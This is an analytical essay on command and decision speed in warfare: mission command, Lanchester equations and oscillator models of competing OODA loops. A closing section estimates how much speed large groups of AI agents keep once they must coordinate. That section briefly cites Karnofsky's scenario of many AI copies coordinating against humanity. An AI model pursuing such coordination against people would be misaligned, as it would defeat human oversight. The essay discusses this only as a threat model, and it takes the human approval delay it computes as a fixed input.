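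Boyd wanted commanders to move the main effort during a battle as openings appeared, but he acknowledged that a blitzkrieg force finds it difficult to both keep up a fast tempo and stay cohesive if it has to shift its strength repeatedly and rapidly. He didn't elaborate, but changing the main effort takes an explicit message to everyone, and until it arrives some units are still supporting the old one. If the message takes 30 minutes to reach the last unit and the main effort changes every two hours, the force is divided for a quarter of the time. If a commander trying to outpace the enemy changes it every 40 minutes, the force is divided for three quarters of the time.

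Boyd's defence against blitzkrieg uses delaying actions to slow the attacking columns and wear down their cohesion, which rapid shifting has already strained.

### Permission or intent

A lieutenant has orders to attack an enemy roadblock from the front, but she finds that a farm track shown as blocked on her map leads behind it. In one version of this example, she has to ask permission through her company and then her battalion. In the other, she knows that her commander wants the road open by dark, and she acts on that. The times below are invented, because the manuals contain no measured approval times.

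| Step | Asks permission | Acts on intent |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the track and works out what it means | 4 | 4 |
| Decides on her own authority | – | 2 |
| Sends a request, or tells company and neighbours what she is doing | 2 | 2 |
| Company commander is busy (5), then considers the request (3) | 8 | – |
| Company passes the request to battalion | 2 | – |
| Battalion commander is busy (8), then considers the request (6) | 14 | – |
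| Answer returns through company | 4 | – |
| Briefs her squads and moves | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **44** | **18** |

If the enemy blocks the track after half an hour, the lieutenant who asked permission arrives too late, even though everyone in the chain did their job and nobody took more than six minutes to think.

Getting permission takes 30 of her 44 minutes: eight for messages, nine for thinking, and 13 for waiting on busy commanders. Instant, perfect radios would therefore cut her total only to 36 minutes. Lieutenants who act on intent avoid the waiting, which gets worse when several people ask at once. If three such requests reach the battalion commander together, the last one waits an extra 12 minutes while he deals with the others.

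Each headquarters in the example adds about 15 minutes, so the number of layers matters a lot. The Marine Corps suggests that one person can effectively command between three and seven subordinates, and fewer when supervising each one closely. Directing 49 teams takes two layers of commanders if each can manage seven subordinates, but four layers if each can manage only three. Close supervision therefore adds delay both because each request has to wait for an answer and because it has to pass through more layers.

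But the battalion commander might have known something that the lieutenant didn't. Perhaps he had planned to bombard that track, or another platoon was already on it. Suppose such a clash takes an hour to untangle, and that asking permission would always have prevented it. Acting on intent saves 26 minutes on every move, so it still saves time on average unless more than about two moves in five end in a clash. This calculation doesn't apply if the other platoon opens fire on hers, because no amount of time saved makes up for that. The Marine Corps accepts detailed control for some technical and procedural tasks, and a force might reasonably centralize its artillery plan while leaving routes to lieutenants.

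MCDP 6 opens with a short story that makes the case for delegation. A lieutenant reports that the hill she is supposed to attack is deserted. Her company tells her to wait for the scheduled bombardment anyway, because the battalion wants all its attacks synchronized. She is in position 15 minutes early, and the guns shell the empty hill for five minutes. When she asks what to do next, she is told to wait.

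The hero of the story is a captain in another battalion. He learns from a helicopter pilot that an enemy column is coming through ground that planners had marked as impassable. He sees that his orders are obsolete, keeps the aim of finding and destroying the main enemy force, and picks a crossroads for an ambush. Then he radios the battalion commander, because the plan only works if the whole battalion turns left. The Marine Corps wrote the story to teach a lesson, so it isn't evidence that the lesson is right. Knowing the aim lets the captain form a plan within minutes, but even in this story he needs other people's agreement when the plan requires them to move.

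### What delegation costs

One drawback of coordinating with few messages is wasted effort. For example, two platoons might notice the same unguarded bridge and each send a patrol to check it. One message would have made the second patrol unnecessary, but if everyone sent such messages about everything, the force would be back to explicit coordination. A force that wants to keep radio traffic low probably has to accept some duplicated work.

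Conflicting moves are more serious. In the Marine Corps story, a neighbouring captain takes command of one of the hero's platoons during a fight, without asking. The hero is furious until he realizes that the platoon had in effect become part of the neighbour's battle, and lets it go. It works out well because both captains happen to read the situation the same way. The Marine Corps tells commanders that subordinates with initiative will sometimes do unexpected things, so delegation makes a commander less certain about his own side.

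A subordinate can also be wrong. Salute's *The Problem of Mission Command* uses the example of George Custer, whose boldness brought him success in the American Civil War but led to his death and his men's at the Little Bighorn in 1876. One disaster doesn't show how often initiative goes wrong, or how many disasters followed from waiting for orders. The Prussian army considered both risks. According to Small Wars Journal, its officers had "bounded initiative", with limits to prevent a free-for-all, and within those limits the army preferred mistakes to hesitation.

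Another danger of shared pictures is that the more alike people see things, the less likely anyone is to notice a common mistake. Suppose three commanders each have a 70 per cent chance of reading a situation correctly. If they judge independently, all three will be wrong about 3 per cent of the time, so there is nearly always somebody to object. If they all rely on the same picture, all three will be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and nobody will object. Boyd's theory makes this danger harder to avoid because implicit coordination needs people to see things alike. Boyd did want people with different skills in the group, but he didn't explain how they could differ enough to catch each other's errors and still predict each other's moves.

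Electronic maps can spread a mistake very quickly. In a fictional story in MCDP 6, a general wants every headquarters to look at the same display, which shows enemy helicopters streaming along one route for six hours. The helicopters turn out to be a row of power lines blowing in the wind, and the general finds out only because a sergeant had already checked. An article in Small Wars Journal makes a similar complaint about the US Army's real systems. They take a great deal of time to produce a seamless common picture that is partly fictional, and staffs focus on the systems instead of the operation. The article adds that the false picture discourages subordinates from using their initiative. A lieutenant who can see that the display is wrong has to argue with everyone who is looking at it.

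### What takes years to build

A commander can state an intent or name a main effort in a couple of minutes. Either works only if the people who hear it interpret it in roughly the same way, which depends on things the commander can't create by announcing them.

Training is the slowest of these. Boyd relied on General Günther Blumentritt, who described a body of German officers with exactly the same training over "the long years of peace", the same tactical education and the same way of thinking. On this account, an army has to start training its officers many years before the war in which it wants to act fast. It also has to repeat the training with every new class, because it can't copy a trained officer the way an operator can copy an AI agent. Officers who all learn to think the same way are also almost certain to make the same mistakes.

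Boyd's evidence is also limited. His account of the German system relies heavily on what German generals said after the war, including Hermann Balck, whose emphasis on trust he quotes with approval. His sources include BDM Corporation's *Generals Balck and Von Mellenthin on Tactics* (1980). The generals knew the system firsthand, but they were describing their own profession's methods from memory and had little reason to dwell on misunderstood orders.

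A battalion can build common experience, and pick up many of the habits Boyd wanted, in a few months of hard training together, with exercises in which things go wrong unexpectedly. The Marine Corps recommends exercises in which a headquarters is "destroyed" or the radios fail at a critical moment, so that people practise working without instructions.

Trust takes longer to build than a training programme might suggest, because it grows between particular people and only when something is at stake. A captain learns whether her colonel will back her by making an honest mistake and seeing what he does. If he ruins her career over it, the other captains will start asking permission, whatever is in the manual. The Marine Corps warns against this "zero-defects" attitude for that reason.

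Writing mission command into doctrine has not been enough to make it happen in practice. Another article in Small Wars Journal argues that the US military officially embraces mission command but shuns it in practice because its culture discourages it. The US Army's Combat Studies Institute compiled a book of 16 historical cases to teach the idea, and says that none shows leaders practising it perfectly. Some of this gap is to be expected, since no ideal is carried out perfectly in war. But it also means that a force can be decentralized in doctrine while its lieutenants still wait for an answer on the radio before they act.

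An army can quickly lose what it has built in this way. The Marine Corps wants to keep the same people together in units and staffs, but admits that casualties will make this harder. Nine platoon leaders who have all learned to predict each other form 36 pairs. If the battalion replaces three of them, only 15 of those pairs are left, so losing a third of the leaders destroys more than half of the working relationships. Even if the replacements have had identical training and understand the commander's intent, their neighbours will have to ask them for a while what they are going to do.

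## Mathematical models of competing decision cycles

The best-known mathematical model of combat has no decision cycle in it. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published it in 1916. It describes two forces, Blue and Red, whose members can all aim at each other. If *B* and *R* are the numbers still fighting, then

d*B*/d*t* = −*rR*

d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

Here *r* is the rate at which one Red fighter puts Blue fighters out of action, and *b* is the rate at which one Blue fighter does the same to Red. During the battle, *bB*² and *rR*² shrink by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays constant, which is Lanchester's square law. If 1,000 Blue fighters meet 800 equally effective Red ones and both sides fight to the end, Blue has √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 left. A force outnumbered two to one needs fighters who are four times as effective to match its opponent.

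The starting numbers and the two constants determine the result. If *b* doubles, the equations give the same answer whether the reason is better rifles or a headquarters that gets its units to the right place sooner. Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, find this acceptable when an analyst is fitting the equations to a long battle in which neither side changed its approach. But they think such battles are rare, and that it is hard to estimate the constants in advance or to know how they would change if a force reorganized itself. They therefore split each constant into a physical part, for the weapons, and an organizational part, which comes from a second set of equations that describes decision cycles.

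### Points moving round a circle

In the second set of equations, each decision-maker is a point moving round a circle, and one full turn is one OODA loop. Left alone, each point moves at its own speed. Two pulls then change that speed. One draws the point towards the positions of its colleagues. The other draws it towards a position some chosen angle *ahead* of its opponents. For decision-maker *i*,

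speed of *i* = *ω*ᵢ + *σ* Σ sin(*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ) + *ζ* Σ sin(*θ*ₖ + *φ* − *θ*ᵢ)

where *ω*ᵢ is the speed that *i* would have alone and each *θ* is a position on the circle. The first sum runs over the colleagues *j* with whom *i* has a link, and the second over the opponents *k* whom *i* faces. The *coupling* *σ* is the strength of the response to colleagues, *ζ* is the strength of the response to opponents, and *φ* is the lead that the side is aiming for. This is a version of the Kuramoto-Sakaguchi model, which physicists developed in the 1980s to study how oscillating things fall into step.

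The effect of the first pull can be seen in a model with no enemy and two officers on the same staff, one of whom would complete six cycles an hour alone and the other four. The pulls on them are equal and opposite, so one gains as much speed as the other loses. If the coupling is strong enough to hold them together, both complete five cycles an hour. In a larger group the pulls also cancel in pairs, so members who lock together all move at the average of the speeds they would have alone, and the slow members hold back the fast ones.

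Two officers stay locked together only if the coupling between them is at least half the difference between their natural speeds (in the same units). If it equals the difference, the faster officer settles 30 degrees ahead of the slower one. Stronger coupling narrows the gap, but they still move at the average of their natural speeds.

The averaging probably overstates the speed of groups with one slow member. Suppose nine people can each complete six cycles an hour and a tenth can complete only one. The average is 5.5, so the tenth person slows the others by less than a tenth. In the model, that person also speeds up from one cycle an hour to 5.5, with no loss in the quality of the decisions. If the other nine had to wait for the tenth person's approval in every cycle, the whole group would complete only one cycle an hour.

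### Coherence and lead

The link between the circle and the battle depends on two measurements. *Coherence*, written *O*, measures how close together a side's members are on the circle. It is the length of the arrow produced by averaging the arrows from the centre to each member. *O* is 1 if all the members are at the same point and 0 if they are evenly spread round the circle. Two members have a coherence of 0.9 when they are 52 degrees apart and 0.3 when they are 145 degrees apart.

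The *lead*, written Δ, is the angle between one side's average position and the other's. Ahern and colleagues then set the organizational part of a side's effectiveness to

*O*(1 + sin Δ)/2

and multiply it by the physical effectiveness of the weapons. The opponent uses the same formula with its own coherence and a lead of −Δ. A fully coherent side scores 0.5 when the two are level, 1 when it is 90 degrees ahead and 0 when it is 90 degrees behind.

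This formula is an assumption, and nothing else in the model makes a side that is ahead fight better. A run in which the leading side wins is therefore not evidence that leading helps in a real battle. The model can show what would follow if being ahead did help in this way, including some consequences that are hard to guess from the formula.

If two sides have equal numbers and weapons, and one is 30 degrees ahead of a fully coherent opponent, the opponent scores (1 − sin 30°)/2 = 0.25. If the leading side has a coherence of 0.9, it scores 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and wins easily. If its coherence is only 0.3, it scores 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 and loses, although it is still 30 degrees ahead.

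The square law converts these scores into casualties. If each side starts with 2,100 fighters and the scores stay fixed, the coherent leader destroys its opponent and has about 1,670 fighters left. The incoherent leader loses all its fighters, and its opponent has about 660 left.

The same arithmetic gives the least coherence with which a side can break even against a fully coherent opponent.

| Lead | Opponent's score | Coherence needed to break even |
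|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 30° | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 60° | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 90° | 0.00 | any |

A force does worse if it gives up much of its coherence for a small lead. It does better if it gives up almost any amount of coherence for a large lead, because an enemy that is 90 degrees behind does no damage, however many guns it has. This seems too extreme for a real battle, and the exact trade-off comes from the choice to multiply coherence by a sine. But any model of Boyd's warning that rapidity without harmony ends in disorder needs some trade-off between speed and coherence, and the formula at least makes one explicit.

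The circle itself causes a more serious problem, because a side that is a full turn ahead is back at the same point as its opponent and scores as if they were level. A side 210 degrees ahead scores as if it were 150 degrees behind. Ahern and colleagues chose the sine so that the advantage would vary smoothly all the way round. But in the earlier example of the town, the defender was in trouble because he was three whole moves late, and this formula would give him no penalty. The model suits two sides that stay within a fraction of a cycle of each other, but it is a poor guide when one side completes ten cycles for each of the other's.

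### A hierarchy against a loose network

In their first test, Ahern and colleagues give each side 21 decision-makers, 2,100 fighters and equally good weapons. Blue is a hierarchy with one person at the top, four below and 16 at the bottom. Red is a random network in which any two members have a 40 per cent chance of a direct link, which gives it roughly four times as many links as Blue. To compensate for having fewer links, Blue's members respond to each other much more strongly (a coupling of 8, against 0.5 for Red), as a crude stand-in for discipline and training. Sixteen members of each side face an opponent directly, and the other five have contact only with their own side.

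The researchers then vary the lead each side aims for, from 0 to 180 degrees, and record which side wins. Red wins across more of the range.

In one run, Blue tries to be 45 degrees ahead of Red and Red tries to be 30 degrees ahead of Blue, so they can't both succeed. In a simplified version of the equations, which treats each side as fully coherent, Blue settles a little under two degrees ahead. With equal natural speeds it would have settled at 7.5 degrees, half the difference between the two aims, but Red's members are slightly faster on average. Blue still wins the run, and in the simplified version it has about 500 of its 2,100 fighters left.

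The lead in this run stays constant because each side keeps adjusting to the other. Red's extra speed gives it a better fixed position, whereas the Marine Corps manuals claim that a faster side's lead grows with every cycle. Blue's advantage does grow during the battle, because each Red fighter lost leaves one fewer to shoot at Blue. A two-degree lead is therefore eventually enough to destroy a force of the same size.

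When both sides aim to be 90 degrees ahead of each other, the pulls between them cancel and they never lock together. Red keeps its own higher speed and laps Blue repeatedly. Each side is counted as ahead for half of every lap. Red wins because its half comes first, and early losses weaken Blue for the rest of the battle. In Lanchester's equations, a temporary lead at the start can therefore help more than an equal lead later.

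Speed must explain part of Red's overall success in the first test, and perhaps most of it, so the result cannot be credited to decentralization alone. Ahern and colleagues mainly credit Red's denser network, which they think makes Red more robust. But Red's average speed is also about 10 per cent higher, at 0.551 against 0.503. In the simplified version, the shape of the internal networks drops out of the equations, and two sides with equal speeds would be interchangeable. The researchers found that this version still reproduces the pattern of wins and losses well. A run with identical average speeds would have separated the effect of speed from that of the network.

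Blue is a hierarchy only in who has contact with whom. Junior members influence their superiors as strongly as their superiors influence them, and the model contains no orders or approvals, so Blue is not centralized in the sense that matters for mission command. Two juniors in different branches can influence each other only through three intermediaries, which slows the spread of adjustments. The model therefore compares well-connected groups with poorly connected ones, and an army of either kind could let its lieutenants decide for themselves.

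### What losses do to attention

The network matters more once casualties affect decision-making. In one variant, a side pays less attention to the enemy's cycle as its own numbers fall, which greatly widens the range over which Red wins. If Red aims for a lead of about 54 to 90 degrees, it wins whatever Blue aims for. In the run that Blue won without this change, Blue is now narrowly ahead for most of the battle. But Red's members stay in closer step with each other, and Blue collapses once Red has caught up.

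In another variant, a side reacts more strongly to its opponents' actions as it takes losses, about twice as strongly at half strength and nearly ten times as strongly at a tenth. The two sides become almost evenly matched, with many stalemates. But in the run where both aim for 90 degrees, Red's coherence repeatedly drops, and after the largest drop its numbers fall steadily. Its members are now influenced more by the enemy than by each other, and sixteen of them are chasing individual opponents while the other five have none to chase. Blue, a hierarchy with much stronger internal coupling, stays coherent throughout and so copes better in this run than Red's network.

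It would take historical evidence to show whether armies behave in either way after losses. But the second variant describes a plausible danger for anyone who takes "get inside the enemy's loop" as an instruction. The members nearest the enemy could react to him more and more closely, moving further from the rest of their own force each time.

### Moving reserves

In these tests the fighters are a single pool. Ahern and colleagues also divide them among units that can reinforce each other. Fighters move towards units that face worse odds, and move fastest between units whose commanders are at the same point in their decision cycles. If two commanders are at opposite points, no fighters move between their units.

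The simplest case gives each side 12 units. Ten have 10 fighters each, two at the rear have 100 each, and only three units on each side are in contact with the enemy. Everyone has the same natural speed, so any advantage has to come from coupling. If Red's members ignore each other completely and both sides respond fairly strongly to the enemy, Blue does best with a moderate internal coupling of about 0.6, which is enough to bring up the reserves. Once Blue's coupling passes 1, Red starts to win, because Blue's front-line commanders are trying to outpace their opponents but are held back by colleagues at the rear who have no opponents.

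The best amount of coupling also depends on how much the enemy uses. If Red raises its own coupling far enough, it loses its lead in the decision cycle too, and Blue's faster reinforcements start to matter again. When members have random natural speeds, the clear pattern breaks up where the two sides are closely matched. So the 0.6 figure shouldn't be applied to a real staff.

The last case sets a concentrated force against a connected one, with 13,750 fighters on each side. Red puts 2,750 in each of five isolated units and makes no attempt to stay ahead in the decision cycle. Blue spreads its force over 50 linked units, with 500 fighters in each of the five that face Red and 250 in each of the others. Blue starts outnumbered by more than five to one at the points of contact. With enough internal coupling, it brings up reserves in time and wins, and in a small "sweet spot" it wins even with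 weapons slightly less lethal than Red's. Too much coupling makes Blue inward-looking and reduces its combat power.

Increasing the rate at which Blue can move its fighters, by up to 15 times, doesn't clearly widen the conditions under which it wins. This is a little surprising, and the researchers say it needs further study, but it fits the distinction between speed of movement and tempo. Moving fighters faster is of little use when commanders disagree about where to send them. Greater firepower has a simpler effect, since a side with lethal enough weapons wins however well the other side decides.

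The result in this case also depends heavily on the definition of coherence. If coherence means that the *whole* force is in step, Red's five isolated units score badly and Blue benefits a great deal from its coupling. The networked version measures only whether each unit is in step with its neighbours. A unit without neighbours automatically scores 1, so Red isn't penalized and coupling helps Blue much less. Which measure is suitable depends on how much a decentralized force's units need to coordinate. Twenty patrols searching separate valleys may do well without keeping in step, but if they share one artillery battery or have to cross the same bridge, they have to coordinate.

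### A third party

The models so far contain only two sides. *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues, 2020) adds a neutral group, Green, which responds to Blue and Red but doesn't try to get ahead of either. The model is meant for cases like Afghanistan after 2001, where the NATO coalition fought the Taliban while training Afghans to take over security. Blue has contact with Green through five leaders on each side, and Red has contact with Green through 16 lower-ranking members.

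The researchers increase the lead that Blue aims for over Red and observe where the three groups settle. With fairly weak links between the groups, Blue's lead over Green rises steadily at first. When Blue aims for more than about 107 degrees over Red, the groups no longer settle into fixed positions. Beyond about 156 degrees they settle again, but with Green ahead of Blue, and Blue's lead over Red is largest in this region. There is only a very narrow range in which Blue leads both other groups and Green leads Red.

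Zuparic and colleagues read this as a warning about greedy strategies, since a side that tries too hard to outpace its rival may let a neutral party get ahead of it. They add that Blue might sometimes accept this to gain Green's trust. Both ideas are sensible, but the reversal results in large part from representing decision cycles as a circle. A point 180 degrees ahead of another is also 180 degrees behind it, so an aim close to 180 degrees hardly distinguishes leading from following. Red also doesn't try to lead in these runs. The safer conclusion is that two groups' pursuit of advantage can move a third group that wasn't competing, which a model with only two sides can't represent.

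### Delays in command

Another line of work begins with what happens between a decision and its effect. Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, proposed the dynamic OODA loop in 2005. According to Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Brehmer thought that Boyd's loop worked as a theory of winning and losing but was too incomplete to describe command. Boyd's loop omits planning, delays in the system and any condition for stopping, so it makes speed look like the aim.

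An order takes time to arrive, units take time to carry it out, and reports of the result take time to come back. These delays can make faster decisions worse. Suppose a commander wants ten companies at a bridge and has four. He sends for six more, which need two hours to get there. If he checks every two hours, he finds ten at the next check and stops. If he checks every hour and reacts only to what he sees, he still finds four after the first hour and sends for another six, so he ends up with 16. The shorter decision cycle makes him overshoot because he acts again before his first order can show any effect. He can avoid this by keeping track of the units already on the road, but that relies on a better picture of the situation, not on speed.

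In *Modelling command and control*, Spak and Carlerby extend Brehmer's loop. Their version has separate steps for gathering data, orientation, planning, influence (leading and directing subordinates) and communication, and it places the forces that carry out the orders outside the command system. Orientation includes deciding when the mission is over, whereas in the circle models everyone keeps cycling until the fight ends. Spak and Carlerby also hold that a force whose members coordinate themselves still needs at least one level of command to supply the intent. They object to judging command by results alone, since a good result may come from the fighting units or from the enemy's mistakes, and the same difficulty arises with Lanchester's constants.

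A simple sum shows how much a faster decision can save. Lu, Ma and Wang (2022), in *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments*, give the minimum time for a loop as four transfers of information, plus the time to decide, the time to deploy and the time to engage. Suppose each transfer takes five minutes, deciding takes 20, deploying 30 and engaging 10. The loop then takes 80 minutes. A staff that decides instantly cuts it to 60, so removing *all* of the decision time makes the loop only a quarter shorter. (The sum applies to a force that finishes each step before it starts the next, which Storr denies that competent armies do.)

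The rest of the paper by Lu and colleagues is less useful. They simulate a tank battle in which they set the judgement times by hand and give the smaller force a longer one. With 700 tanks against 200, the larger force has a judgement time of 0.1 and the smaller one 1.0. The researchers gave the larger force both advantages, so any benefit from speed in the simulation is partly due to numbers.

Simpson and colleagues use Brehmer's loop to argue about AI in military headquarters. They think designers concentrate on making command more responsive, and that a system built only for speed will be fragile. It may fail to recognize an event unlike any it has experienced and keep recommending decisions just as quickly. They would prefer a system that is deliberately exposed to small shocks, remembers them and prepares for worse ones. This is a design argument that no experiment or simulation supports,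 but it identifies a gap in all the equations above, in which deciding faster never makes decisions worse. A model of this danger would need a term for decision quality that falls as speed rises, and someone would have to measure how steeply it falls.

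## How much of an AI speed advantage survives coordination

Large groups of AI agents face much the same trade-off between speed and coherence as the forces in the combat models. A simple calculation shows which assumptions most affect how much of their speed they keep.

### Many fast copies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated speed and numbers separately in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum). He defined a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing thinking system (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). The second definition assumes good coordination, since a large group that coordinated badly wouldn't meet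 it.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of one model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compared such a group to a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

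In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues mainly from how many AIs there could be. He thinks the computers needed to train the first human-level AI could then run up to hundreds of millions of copies for a year. But he assumes that people somehow keep designing systems that coordinate with each other against humanity. That is reasonable in an essay about whether such a group could win, but the essay includes no estimate of how much speed the AIs would lose by coordinating.

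AI agents may be able to coordinate quickly. A person taking over a colleague's work might need 40 minutes to read a 10,000-word file, and an agent that reads 50 times faster would need 48 seconds. Copies of one model also start with identical training, whereas Blumentritt's German officers needed long years of peace to get theirs. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of one to three of their smartest models, there would be "basically 10 minds". He was worried about who chooses those minds' values, but the similarity between copies should also help them predict each other.

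Two copies of an AI model can form different pictures of a situation despite identical training. Boyd included new information in orientation, so the copies' orientations start to differ as soon as they read different files.

### Stale work and checking

Suppose 1,000 agents work on one project and each finishes a change every ten minutes. While one agent makes a change, the others make 999. If each of those has a one-in-a-thousand chance of altering something the agent relies on, the agent's work will be out of date when it finishes 63 per cent of the time. In a group of ten agents, this happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

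Making every agent 50 times faster doesn't change these percentages, because the others still make 999 changes in the 12 seconds that each change now takes. The defender of the town also had information that was several moves old, but here the moves come from the agent's own side. Redoing stale work does take less time when agents are faster. An agent that starts again whenever its work goes stale needs at most about 2.7 attempts on average, which now take roughly half a minute.

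The work also has to be checked. Another agent can do that in seconds, but a copy of the agent that made a mistake may well overlook it. A person might catch more mistakes but would take longer.

### An illustrative cycle

Take an invented institution with a cycle of 24 hours, made up of 4 hours of thought, 16 of coordination (meetings, drafts, sign-offs) and 4 of outside delay, such as a laboratory test. A group of agents is 50 times faster at thought and coordination but has to wait just as long for the test. If the agents need *k* times as much coordination work as the people do, then

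agents' cycle = (4 + 16*k*)/50 + 4 hours

| Case | People (hours) | Agents (hours) | Agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same coordination work (*k* = 1) | 24 | 4.4 | 5.5-fold |
| Ten times the coordination work | 24 | 7.3 | 3.3-fold |
| Same coordination work, plus a 6-hour human approval | 24 | 10.4 | 2.3-fold |
| No outside delay for either side | 20 | 0.4 | 50-fold |
| No outside delay, ten times the coordination work | 20 | 3.3 | 6.1-fold |

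Outside delay accounts for 4 of the 4.4 hours in the top row, so even infinitely fast agents would have only a 6-fold speed advantage. Approval adds more delay than a tenfold increase in coordination because the person giving it works at human speed.

The agents lose their whole lead only when coordination is so wasteful that *k* reaches about 62, where the two cycles take equally long. The outside delay doesn't change this figure, because it is the same for both sides. The figure is higher than 50 because the agents also save nearly four hours of thinking, which they can use to coordinate.

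With the same numbers, coordination can increase the agents' lead. If one official could make the decision alone, the human cycle would take 8 hours, half of it waiting. One agent would take about 4.1 hours, making it about twice as fast. Adding 16 hours of coordination to the human cycle raises the agents' lead to 5.5-fold, because agents can speed up most of the extra work. The lead would stay larger than for the lone decision unless agents needed more than about 25 times as much coordination as people.

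Without the outside delay, a lone agent has the full 50-fold lead, and any added coordination work reduces it. So coordination tends to widen the lead where outside delays had kept it small, and to narrow it where agents could otherwise run at full speed. Requiring human approval can eliminate the lead altogether. If the lone agent had to wait six hours for a person's consent, it would take 10.1 hours and finish after the official.

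This arithmetic can understate the agents' lead in at least two ways. First, agents can work at night, whereas an institution that works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and starts on Monday morning finishes its 24 hours of work on Wednesday afternoon, 56 hours after it began. That makes the agents' lead nearly 13-fold. Second, agents with better judgement might need fewer cycles. If people need five rounds of testing and the agents need two, the people take 120 hours and the agents 8.8, a lead of nearly 14-fold.

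Amodei and his critics disagree partly over how much time such judgement can save. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that Amodei seems to consider AI systems that are 100 times faster than people, when they could also be radically smarter. Amodei's footnote accepts that AI will keep getting smarter, but he expects other factors to eventually limit the effect. He also finds it implausible that real-world data and social factors would leave better-than-human intelligence with little to add. In the example, better judgement removes three rounds of testing, but the remaining two still involve eight hours of waiting.

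### One job and a thousand agents

The tenfold growth in coordination was a guess. Computer engineers have formulas for how overhead grows when many processors share a job. The oldest goes back to Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. If a fraction σ of a job has to be done in sequence, then *p* processors can speed it up by a factor of at most

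*p*/(1 + σ(*p* − 1))

which never exceeds 1/σ. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl thought that about 40 per cent of the instructions in the programs of his day were sequential housekeeping. He expected that engineers might halve this share but would probably never cut it to a third, so he put the ceiling at a speedup of between five and seven.

Amdahl's law makes extra processors useless beyond some point, but never harmful. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, adds a term for the harm:

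*p*/(1 + σ(*p* − 1) + κ*p*(*p* − 1))

Here σ is *contention*, which comes from tasks that must be done in sequence or from queueing for something that only one member can use at a time. The new term, κ, is *coherency*, the delay from keeping everyone's copies of the data consistent. This delay grows with the number of pairs in the group.

Suppose a job would take one agent 1,000 hours, σ is 0.03 and κ is 0.0001. Then 30 hours of the job can't be split between agents, the other 970 can, and each agent has to spend six minutes staying consistent with each of the others.

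| Agents | Unshareable work (hours) | Each agent's share of the rest | Time spent on colleagues | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 970 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 97 | 0.9 | 127.9 | 7.8 |
| 98 | 30 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 49.6 | 20.2 |
| 300 | 30 | 3.2 | 29.9 | 63.1 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 99.9 | 130.9 | 7.6 |

The group works fastest with about 98 agents, because beyond that number each new member takes up more of the others' time than it saves them. (In general the peak is at √((1 − σ)/κ).) A thousand agents take slightly longer than ten. Under Amdahl's law alone, with no time spent on colleagues, the thousand would finish in 31 hours.

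Faster communication helps up to a point. If agents need 3.6 seconds per colleague instead of six minutes, the best group size rises to about 985 agents, but the group still takes 32 hours because 30 hours of the work can't be divided among them.

Both parameters depend heavily on the task. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) lists text search and read-only queries as jobs where both are zero, so a thousand agents reading separate documents might well work about a thousand times as fast as one. Gunther's worst cases are online reservations and updates to database records, where everyone needs to change the same data, and a thousand agents editing one program look more like those.

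The steep losses also depend on the assumption that every agent has to deal with every other. If each agent in a group of a thousand deals with only ten colleagues, it spends one hour on them instead of 100, and the job again takes 32 hours. An operator therefore has a strong reason to divide the work so that most agents can ignore each other. Boyd's main effort was meant to let companies do the same.

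These formulas could apply to people as well as machines. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) applies them to groups of robots, and Gunther compares his pairwise term to Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A comparison between agents and people therefore has to include coordination overhead for both.

Suppose people and agents work on the same 1,000-hour job, and agents do everything 50 times faster. Each person needs an hour to coordinate with each colleague. Each agent needs the equivalent of six minutes at human speed, which takes it about seven seconds. The fastest group of people has 31 members and finishes in 91 hours, while the fastest group of agents finishes in about one hour. The agents' lead is therefore 92-fold as a group, compared with 50-fold individually. If agents instead need the equivalent of an hour per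 colleague and people need six minutes, the group lead falls to 27-fold.

The 30 hours of work that can't be shared might also be spent on a test bench or with a human reviewer, which agents can't speed up. If people and agents both need six minutes per colleague, 98 people would take about 50 hours and 98 agents about 30, so the agents would be only 1.6 times as fast. The formulas can't show which of these cases is realistic, so answering that takes measurements like those in the experiments with groups of AI agents.

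### Output per hour and time to respond

So far the agents have divided one job among themselves. Gunther's formula also applies to *throughput*, the number of tasks a group completes per hour, and in that case a large group can respond very slowly.

Suppose each agent handles its own requests and takes ten minutes per request when working alone. With the same two parameters, 98 agents complete about 20 times as many requests per hour as one agent, but each request takes 49 minutes because the agents hold each other up. With 1,000 agents, each request takes nearly 22 hours. A person working alone at a fiftieth of an agent's speed would finish one in a little over eight hours. An operator who wants a quick reaction to a surprise is therefore better off with a small group, even if a larger one gets through more work.

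In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson offered a more hopeful argument about large groups. Amdahl had assumed a job of fixed size, he objected, but people with a bigger machine usually take on a bigger problem. If the part that can be shared grows with the number of processors, *p*, the speedup is σ + (1 − σ)*p*, which is about 970 for 1,000 processors and a σ of 0.03. Similarly, an AI collective might investigate 970 times as many leads as a single agent in the same number of hours, though it wouldn't reach its first decision any earlier.

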